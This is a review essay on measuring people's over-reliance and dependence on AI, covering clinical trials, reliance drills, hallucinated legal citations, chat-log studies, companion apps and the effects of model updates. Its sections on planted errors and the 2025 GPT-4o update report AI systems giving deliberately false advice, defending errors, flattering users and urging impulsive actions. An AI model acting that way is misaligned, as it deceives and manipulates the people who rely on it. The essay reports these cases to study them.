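One weakness of the main reanalyses is that their ideal decision-maker could recognise every error, even those no real person could have spotted, which inflates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a more cautious benchmark that groups similar questions together. The problem would be worse for an AI whose errors fall at random, like Agent B in the bookkeeping example, because nothing about a job would show that the agent was about to fail. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, the best policy is then to follow whichever of the person and the AI is right more often.

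### Measuring influence

Another approach measures how much the AI changed people's decisions. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) applied a set of such measures to four studies of doctors using diagnostic aids. They give the total as 330 clinicians, but the four groups they describe add up to 314. In each study, the clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final diagnosis. One of the measures, the influence index, is the clinicians' agreement with the AI after seeing its advice minus their agreement before, with both figures corrected for chance.

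| | Endoscopy | X-ray | Heart traces (ECG) | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Odds of being right with AI, relative to without | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |

Agreement with the AI was almost the same in the X-ray and MRI studies, but the AI had its largest influence in the X-ray study and none in the MRI study. The MRI radiologists were right 79 percent of the time on their own, about as often as the AI, and they rarely changed their minds. A hospital that looked only at agreement would conclude that both groups relied on the AI to the same extent.

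Campagner and colleagues' main new measure, "appropriate influence", is less convincing. It should be above zero when people use advice better than chance, but it is clearly negative for the X-ray study, in which the AI doubled the odds of a right diagnosis. The cause may be how the measure scores agreement. When a doctor is right and the AI agrees, the case counts as appropriate only if the doctor becomes more confident. The chance baseline assumes that confidence rises half the time and falls half the time, but the confidence of a doctor who is already sure may not change at all. The X-ray figures are also very uncertain because the study had only seven doctors and 12 images.

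### Why these measures fit chatbots poorly

All of these measures need a first answer, one clear piece of advice and a known right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that ordinary chatbot use often lacks all three. Someone planning a holiday might exchange 20 messages with a chatbot before deciding anything. If its first message suggests Portugal, they may compare towns there and never consider Greece. They might then reject every hotel it proposes, which would make the switch fraction zero even though the chatbot had determined where they went.

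The advice may also depend on the first answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items for a survival scenario and then consulted an AI assistant. Their first rankings contained an average of 2.2 poor choices, and the worse the ranking, the worse the assistant's advice. The assistant repeated some of the users' errors as recommendations, and people who received such recommendations did worse in the end. In a judge-advisor analysis, these cases would look like harmless agreement, and Schemmer and colleagues' ratios would leave them out.

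Asking for a first answer could change behaviour too, since many people use a chatbot to avoid having to think of one. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with predictions about whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made a prediction before seeing the AI's were about as accurate as people who saw the AI's prediction alongside the case. But Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the best achievable scores differed between the two conditions, which makes the similar accuracy harder to interpret.

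For text, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a chatbot's output people keep. One tool they propose, but don't test, is edit distance, the number of characters a person must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. On its own, it would be a poor guide to over-reliance. Someone could make hundreds of edits to give a letter a friendlier tone and still leave the wrong day in place, when changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" takes only two edits and might save someone a wasted journey. They also suggest comparing meaning sentence by sentence, which should show that the rewritten letter still gives the chatbot's day, but not that the day is wrong.

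For questions with no right answer, their test is whether people achieved their goal. Over-reliance would then mean relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome, which researchers might have to check days or weeks later. This definition seems too harsh, because someone who follows good advice about a job interview and loses to a stronger candidate has not over-relied. With enough people, a researcher could compare average outcomes with and without a chatbot's help, but would learn little about any one person.

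### Planted errors and what users do on screen

Researchers can plant errors in a chatbot's answers so that they know which information users should reject. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people use a version of GPT-4 instructed to give false information. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's summary contained 11 errors and its travel advice contained 20. If a participant questioned an error, the chatbot defended it. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors left in the participant's final text. For the ranking, they measured how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

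A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, keypress, copy, paste and pause of more than three seconds. Software divided the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and sorted similar segments into 154 groups. Of these, 54 also predicted over-reliance in data held back for testing. Eighteen of those 54 were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance, and the researchers looked for common habits in them.

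In the trip task, people who over-relied most pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing them. Those who over-relied least pasted one to three a minute and sometimes revised them. They also tended to read the task carefully at the start, and when summarising the article they made small edits to particular words. In the ranking task, heavy over-reliers switched between the chatbot and the form three or four times in ten seconds, looking up one item at a time, while others read the chatbot's answer once, then ranked the items themselves.

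The most surprising habit was a long pause followed by a question to the chatbot. It appeared only among people who over-relied heavily, in a group of nine. They doubted the chatbot's answer and asked things like "But there is no air on the moon?", but then accepted its defence. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking follow-up questions to understand how much people rely on a model. These results suggest that asking the same chatbot a question should not count as checking its answer.

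Some of the findings are close to circular. If a paragraph contains a false admission price, pasting it unedited puts the error straight into the final text, so copying is partly the over-reliance itself and not a sign of it. Participants also had only 15 minutes for each task and had been told to use the chatbot, conditions that would make anyone copy more. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance, so a company that used these habits to flag careless employees would be going well beyond the evidence.

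A test that contains only errors has another flaw, because someone who rejects everything gets a perfect score. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) avoided this by planting errors in only three of five writing projects and counting the rejection of a sound draft as under-reliance. Participants generally judged the projects with errors less accurately than those without, as one would expect if they tended to approve whatever they saw.

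### Reliance drills

Planted errors could also reveal over-reliance outside the laboratory. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly put mistakes into the AI advice their staff receive. Staff who accept a mistake instead of reporting it may be over-reliant. Many companies already run similar tests by sending employees fake scam emails.

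An organisation can edit the advice by hand or instruct a model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to give a convincing wrong answer to a question about a 35-year-old woman with breathlessness and a widely split second heart sound. The model answered that she had a narrowed aortic valve. Without that instruction, it usually gave the right answer, a hole between the heart's upper chambers.

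Before a drill, managers would choose an error that is serious but not obvious, and decide whether they could stop the drill before it did harm. A hospital might let doctors suspend drills during emergencies, while staff who control nuclear weapons should do drills only in a separate training environment. Afterwards, managers would check for harm and explain the drill to staff. They might first warn someone who failed, then train them if the problem continued. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that staff might become anxious, reject good advice, or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors.

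The proposal includes no trial results, and its drills, which plant errors in the AI's advice, would need careful interpretation. It defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone, but a drill does not show what the person would have done alone. A student who accepts the wrong heart diagnosis may simply not know the right one. A single failure is also weak evidence of over-reliance. A doctor who catches nine in ten planted errors is doing well, but has a 65 percent chance of missing at least one over ten drills with one error each. Drills would be more useful for estimating how many errors a whole department misses, and whether that number rises the longer its AI works well.

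### Measuring dependence

Dependence lasts longer than a single decision, so researchers can measure it by taking the AI away and testing people alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) did this in a four-week study. People judged whether items were true or fake more accurately with a chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points per step as the study went on, compared with 3.5 points for judgments made before the chatbot's help. The paper attributes the steeper fall at least partly to short-term dependence or tiredness. Separating the two would require comparing these people with others who did the same amount of work without a chatbot.

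Most of the available tools for measuring emotional dependence are questionnaires. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) presents one, TILLMI, whose answers fall into two related groups, "closeness with LLMs" and "reliance on LLMs". A statement about LLMs working competently and without hallucinations added nothing to the reliance score, so someone could score high on reliance regardless of their experience of errors.

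TILLMI measures trust. Feeling close to a chatbot is also different from depending on it, since a person may enjoy talking to one every evening and hardly miss it when it is gone. The scale described in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* comes nearer to measuring dependence because it includes items on prioritising interactions with the model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also tracking people's mood, stress and anxiety over time. None of these measures would show whether someone is attached to a chatbot's steady manner or to having company.

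### Isolating dependence on consistency

To test whether people depend on a system's consistency as well as its accuracy, researchers would need to hold average accuracy fixed, vary how much it fluctuates over time, and then change the system without notice. For example, two groups might each ask a chatbot 100 questions and get 80 right answers. One group's chatbot would get eight right in every ten, while the other's would alternate between ten and six. The researchers would then lower both to five in ten without telling anyone, and count how many wrong answers each group accepted. Control groups whose chatbots stayed the same would show how much of any change in the number of wrong answers accepted came from tiredness.

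The experiment would also have to vary whether users learn the right answers, because those who never do might not notice that one chatbot was less steady. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the right answers adjusted their reliance to the adviser's track record.

Steady accuracy is also different from giving the same answer every time, and testing the effect of repeated answers would need its own version of the experiment. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), five people saw a model answer the same question about Jupiter and Saturn repeatedly. One said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google." Chen and colleagues separated consistency from correctness and found that contradictions affected every secondary measure of reliance but not how many questions people got right. However, the contradictions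 they studied were within single answers, and the system did not change during the experiment.

No study found so far combines all three steps with a language model. Raees and Papangelis note that most experiments score each decision separately and that few look at how reliance develops. The gauge experiments of the 1990s came close, but they used a much simpler machine and ended by switching the automation off rather than making it less accurate.

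*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) measures how people respond when the quality of an AI's advice suddenly drops during a 30-trial task. People made advantageous moves 70 percent of the time before the drop, 21 percent in the five trials after it, and 33 percent in the last five. Only four of the 48 people in the main individual analysis returned to at least 90 percent of their earlier level. Participants' first answers, given without help, stayed about as good as before, so the decline arose after they saw the advice.

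Some of that loss was unavoidable, because people who lose good advice will do worse even if they never follow bad advice. The loss due to over-reliance is how much worse their final choices were than the ones they would have made alone. The main comparison was between improvement and decline in the AI's quality, so it cannot show whether people used to a steadier system would have lost more.

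## How often do people over-rely on AI in practice?

Nobody knows how often people over-rely on AI overall, because it is hard to establish both that the AI was wrong and that the user accepted what it said. Trials can establish both facts, but only for a few dozen people at a time. Court records, press reports and chat logs cover many more people but usually leave one of these facts uncertain. In trials, doctors often follow a language model's wrong advice. Known cases outside trials make up a very small share of all use, but many more probably go unnoticed.

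### Doctors who receive wrong advice

One of the most direct tests of over-reliance is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a study that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 doctors who took part had all completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

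Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. Doctors who received sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those who received partly flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the group given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other cases. But the trial had no group working without AI, so some of that gap may come from lacking good advice rather than accepting bad advice.

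An adviser that is wrong half the time is also much less accurate than the models doctors now use. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used mistakes that a model actually made in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 doctors in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

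In 48 cases, the doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The doctors gave up their own answer in 17 of these cases (35 percent). Citations seem to have mattered a great deal. When doctors thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up the right one in 15 of 23 cases, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so an especially plausible error could have both made the sources look supportive and persuaded the doctor.

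So CORA's errors were fairly dangerous but infrequent. The 17 cases amount to 2.3 percent of all 736 decisions. A trial that plants many errors measures how people respond to an error, but it is little help in estimating how often they encounter one at work.

Neither trial varied the AI's earlier record. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which the AI began with a good record for every participant. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. This effect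 is far larger than in the language-model trials, and it fits the idea that a short run of successes makes people less careful. But because all the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions, the study can't show how much of the fall was due to them.

Evidence from working clinics is scarcer and less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of the patient and others did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two groups' clinical notes, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors were not directly adopting the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence against over-reliance. If the chatbot mostly suggested what a doctor would have written anyway, the notes would look the same whether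 or not the doctor had thought the case through, and a few accepted errors would barely change the group averages.

### Doctors who reject good advice

The opposite error was more common in Chanda and colleagues' figures. In 171 cases the doctor started with a wrong answer and CORA had the right one, but in 61 of these the doctor did not adopt it. These 61 cases were 8.3 percent of all decisions, more than three times the share in which a doctor gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one. The same figures imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5 percent of the time, so the doctors would have scored five percentage points higher by accepting all its answers.

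*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three other trials with similar results. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, on patient care decisions, doctors with GPT-4 took longer and scored higher than those without it, but did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. The third, from 2026, gave doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they had formed their own. Both arrangements helped, but neither was reliably better than the AI by itself. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that doctors both trusted wrong outputs and distrusted right ones, and made these errors more often with a model that did not use outside tools.

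These comparisons make the AI look somewhat better than it would in practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks. In these, someone has already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts, which is much of a doctor's job. Even so, if a hospital responded to the trials of flawed advice by telling its doctors to be more suspicious of AI, it might lose more correct diagnoses than it saved.

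### Invented citations

Courts offer some of the firmest evidence from outside the laboratory, because anyone can check whether a cited case exists. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin of the business school HEC Paris, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

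The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023. A lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and the brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they kept defending the cases after they were questioned.

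Charlotin had found 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth quarter, a pace that would bring the full quarter to about 200, though he may still find more. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and does not think there are many cases, "all things considered".

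Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Self-represented people may have no other way to get legal help and may not know how to look up a case. Lawyers have fewer excuses, yet the entries involving them rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

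Courts have responded with anything from a warning to suspension. Only 116 of the 587 entries for lawyers record a professional sanction. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

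Clients can suffer too. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented for the appeal.

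Fewer invented cases are reaching the courts probably because the models are inventing fewer, so the falling count does not show that lawyers have become more careful. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey that suggests AI use is rising: 96 percent of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. If the models are inventing fewer cases, a lawyer who never checks citations is less likely to be caught but relies on the model just as much. Hicks also describes errors that looking up citations would not reveal, such as an argument that subtly harms the client.

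Charlotin's database can't give a rate of over-reliance, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations judges missed. A rate is easier to estimate for scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections, and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 citations invented by AI. That is one in 755 of all the references checked, but these include references from earlier years, so the rate for 2025 must have been higher. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the invented citations.

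The rate of invented citations is still low for any single reference. But a paper may cite 50 works, and an author could have caught each invented citation with a quick search. The figure leaves out authors who didn't check but whose references happened to be real, so it is a minimum for how many accepted a reference without checking it.

### Incidents in the press

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for over-reliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI of any kind. They gave the title and description of each of its 1,339 incidents to three language models and counted an incident only if all three labelled it over-reliance, which left 147 incidents, or 11 percent.

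To check the models, one researcher classified 100 of the incidents without seeing their labels. The researcher agreed with 70 percent of the models' positive labels, and the models found 70 percent of the incidents that the researcher considered over-reliance. Since the models labelled most of the database negative, the cases they missed should greatly outnumber their false alarms. If the error rates in the sample held throughout, the database would contain about 300 cases of over-reliance. This estimate is rough, partly because the paper describes a sample with 50 positive labels while its results imply 37. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe trends but not to support stronger claims.

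A larger problem is that, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, such databases contain only what someone has reported publicly or submitted voluntarily, and much of it comes from news articles. A journalist may write about a lawyer who cites imaginary cases, but not about a tenant who misses a clause in a lease. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that the databases pick up stories about general trends or possible weaknesses, which are not incidents. It still considers their counts a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. The 11 percent is therefore a share of what people reported, and cannot be converted into a rate of over-reliance among users.

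Press reports may also leave it unclear whether over-reliance on AI caused a failure. Early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system to help strike targets at the time. Newsweek and other outlets, citing US officials, have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

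### What chat logs reveal

AI companies can study ordinary use directly because they hold the conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning conversations that leave someone with false beliefs, or lead them to judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. This is broader than over-reliance, but it covers cases that have no right answer, such as when someone lets a chatbot decide whether they should leave their partner.

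One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model mostly rated potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would have such an effect, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. It also looked for signs that the effect had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written.

| What the model found | Share of conversations | Roughly |
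|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| A user in a severely vulnerable state | about 0.3% | 1 in 300 |

The averages are low partly because about 40 percent of the conversations concerned software, where the risk was small. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 percent had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner or relative, sent them, and regretted it, saying things like "It wasn't me." In the worst of 3,850 conversations with signs of moderate or severe dependence, people consulted Claude before almost every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first.

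In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

Researchers cannot tell from a log whether someone checked an answer elsewhere. A user who tells Claude "perfect, I'll send this" may show the draft to a friend first, and one who asks about a drug dose may then call a pharmacist, so the study could overstate the harm. It could also miss much of it, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so, and most of those who adopted distorted beliefs did not seem to realise it. Errors by the rating model also matter because severe cases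 are so rare. If it wrongly gave a severe rating to one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 percent.

The study also counts conversations, not people. Someone who depends heavily on Claude might have 30 conversations in a week while another person has one. Because the researchers examined each conversation separately, they could not see whether a user who seemed composed in one had been asking the same question every day for a month.

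### Emotional reliance and the word "addiction"

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate depends on where the company drew the line between attachment and ordinary friendliness. It is also based only on what people type, so it could miss users who are very attached to ChatGPT but don't show it in their messages.

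*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran to test whether chatbots cause such reliance. The 981 participants sent more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 a day each. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

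People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Critics of chatbots usually cite this result, but the trial did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. The randomised comparisons suggest that a warmer voice or more personal topics will not make most people dependent within a month. They are weaker evidence about someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for two years.

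Some users describe their own habit as an addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), they compared the entries with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. They found three main patterns: role play and fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and endless rounds of questions and answers. Some people could not stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, or saw their work and relationships suffer, and one reported chest pain when not chatting.

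These accounts show that some people suffer and cannot easily stop using chatbots. They do not show how many, because the researchers selected entries by people who already saw their use as addictive. They also do not settle whether "addiction" is the right word, since it is not yet a clinical diagnosis for chatbot use. A 2026 review of 12 studies, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, concluded that researchers have not shown people's bonds with chatbots to be true attachment or addiction.

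Calling heavy use an addiction has practical consequences, because treatment for an addiction usually aims to reduce or end the behaviour. That may suit someone who loses whole nights to role play, but someone who talks to a chatbot because they have nobody else would still be lonely after giving it up. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to follow the same people for months and record whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

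## What happens when a system people depend on changes?

An AI system can become more accurate and still leave its users worse off, because they have learned where the old version went wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program that predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will soon be back in hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she may leave some of them out of a support programme they need.

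### How a better system can give worse results

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from Marvin and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so someone who always accepted its answer would break even. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 percent of the time.

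Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and that a worker has learned to compute those and accept Marvin's answer on the other 80. With the game's rewards, the worker's earnings per 100 objects would be as follows (the objects are invented):

| Version of Marvin | What it gets wrong | Earnings with the old habit | Earnings after learning the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 blue squares | $3.20 | |
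| Update with no new errors | 15 small blue squares | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| Update that moves the errors | 15 red circles | $0.20 | $3.40 |

The two updates are equally accurate, but the one that moves the errors costs the worker 3 cents per object until they notice. After that, they earn only a fifth of a cent more per object than they did with the original. If they took 20 objects to notice, they would need another 300 to make up the loss.

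The real workers showed the same pattern. Those whose update added no new errors did better than before, while those whose update moved the errors did worse than workers who got no update, until they learned the new pattern of errors. They could learn it because the game showed them the result of every decision. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback followed a bad adviser about as readily as a good one. Chatbot users could therefore go on making worse decisions for much longer after an update.

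### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

Compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example, the update with no new errors scores 80/80 = 1, and the one that moves the errors scores 65/80 = 0.81. The second update wipes out nearly all of the worker's earnings, even though 0.81 may sound high. The score counts every new error equally, whether or not anyone relied on the system for that kind of case. The researchers therefore also define compatibility with a particular user, which is less demanding because it considers only the cases where that user trusts the AI.

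A more accurate model isn't automatically compatible with the one it replaces. The researchers trained simple programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The programs trained on 5,000 examples were more accurate, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new program got wrong 60 percent of the cases the old one had got right.

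To reduce such errors, the researchers changed what the training process minimises:

Total loss = L + λ × D

L is the usual penalty for errors. D applies that penalty again, but only to cases the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of D. Raising λ made the new programs more compatible. A developer can avoid some new errors this way with little loss of accuracy, but avoiding all of them would reduce accuracy considerably. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, eased this trade-off by fitting the penalty to individual users. The improvement was about 20 percent on average but far larger for a few people.

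### Do updates to language models move the errors too?

An updated model can get things wrong that the old version got right, at least in the small models that researchers have tested. *MUSCLE* (2024) measured these "negative flips" and found rates above 60 percent for some updates and tasks. Flips were more common when the new version was only slightly better overall. Adding a component trained for compatibility reduced them by up to about 40 percent on multiple-choice tasks.

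Some changes in a model's answers are due to chance, since a language model may answer the same question differently on another try. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each model 2,000 exam questions ten times each, and counted a change only if it exceeded the normal variation between runs.

| Update | Change in average accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
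|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

Llama got worse at physics and Qwen got worse at law, though both improved on average. The evidence of a decline is stronger for Llama, because chance could explain the number of losses Qwen had.

People who already rely on a model face a greater risk than these averages suggest, because they have built their routines around what it does well. Among the questions that Llama 3 got right at least eight times in ten, excluding those that both versions always got right, 105 of 187 became reliably worse and none became reliably better. Part of this is a statistical effect, since a score near the top has little room to rise and may have been partly luck. But people with settled habits likewise have more to lose than to gain from an update on the tasks they already delegate.

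A provider could keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs that would identify those requests, such as low confidence on the new model's part, but no single sign worked for every task and update. When they sent the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model, only one of the three examples they describe in detail showed a clear gain. That gain was 1.8 percentage points on a test of 164 programming problems, or about three more right answers. Most of the signs require access to the model's internal calculations, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

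Users' phrasing habits may also cause trouble when a model changes. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analysed chat logs and found that people bring new kinds of task to about two in every three sessions, but settle on two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five sessions. These phrasings differ from person to person. Someone who found by trial and error that a model writes better when told "simple words only" will probably use the same phrase with its successor, whether or not it still helps.

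### Replika

An update can harm people who are attached to a chatbot even if it causes no wrong answers. Replika is an app in which users create an AI companion and talk to it as a friend or partner. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play. The companions kept their names and went on chatting, but many users felt that the companion they knew was gone. The following month Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

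Lai (2026) summarises the research on this episode in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Ciriello and colleagues found that users equated the removal with their companion's death. Users expressed grief and betrayal, and treated the change as a moral wrong rather than a product update.

Jaime Banks studied the shutdown of a similar app, Soulmate. Its users spoke of deletion, departure and death. Those who thought of their companion as a personality that could move tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it existed only within the app were more likely to mourn it as permanently lost.

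These studies show that the grief can be severe, but not how common it is, because people who weren't very upset had little reason to describe their experience. Comparing the two apps is still useful, because Soulmate's users knew that the service had ended, whereas Replika's users could still open the app every day and meet a companion that looked the same but behaved differently.

### The update that flattered people

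On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, the company responded by changing the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

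OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's behaviour had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results.

The company initially said that several changes, each of which seemed helpful alone, had combined badly. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this probably weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with a higher risk of disempowering them. If users tend to approve of such conversations, asking them whether they like an update is a poor way to find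 out whether it will make them over-rely on the system.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. People noticed anyway, since a chatbot's manner shows in every reply. A drop in accuracy on one kind of tax question would have been much harder to spot, and OpenAI might not have restored the old version within a week.

### The protest over GPT-4o

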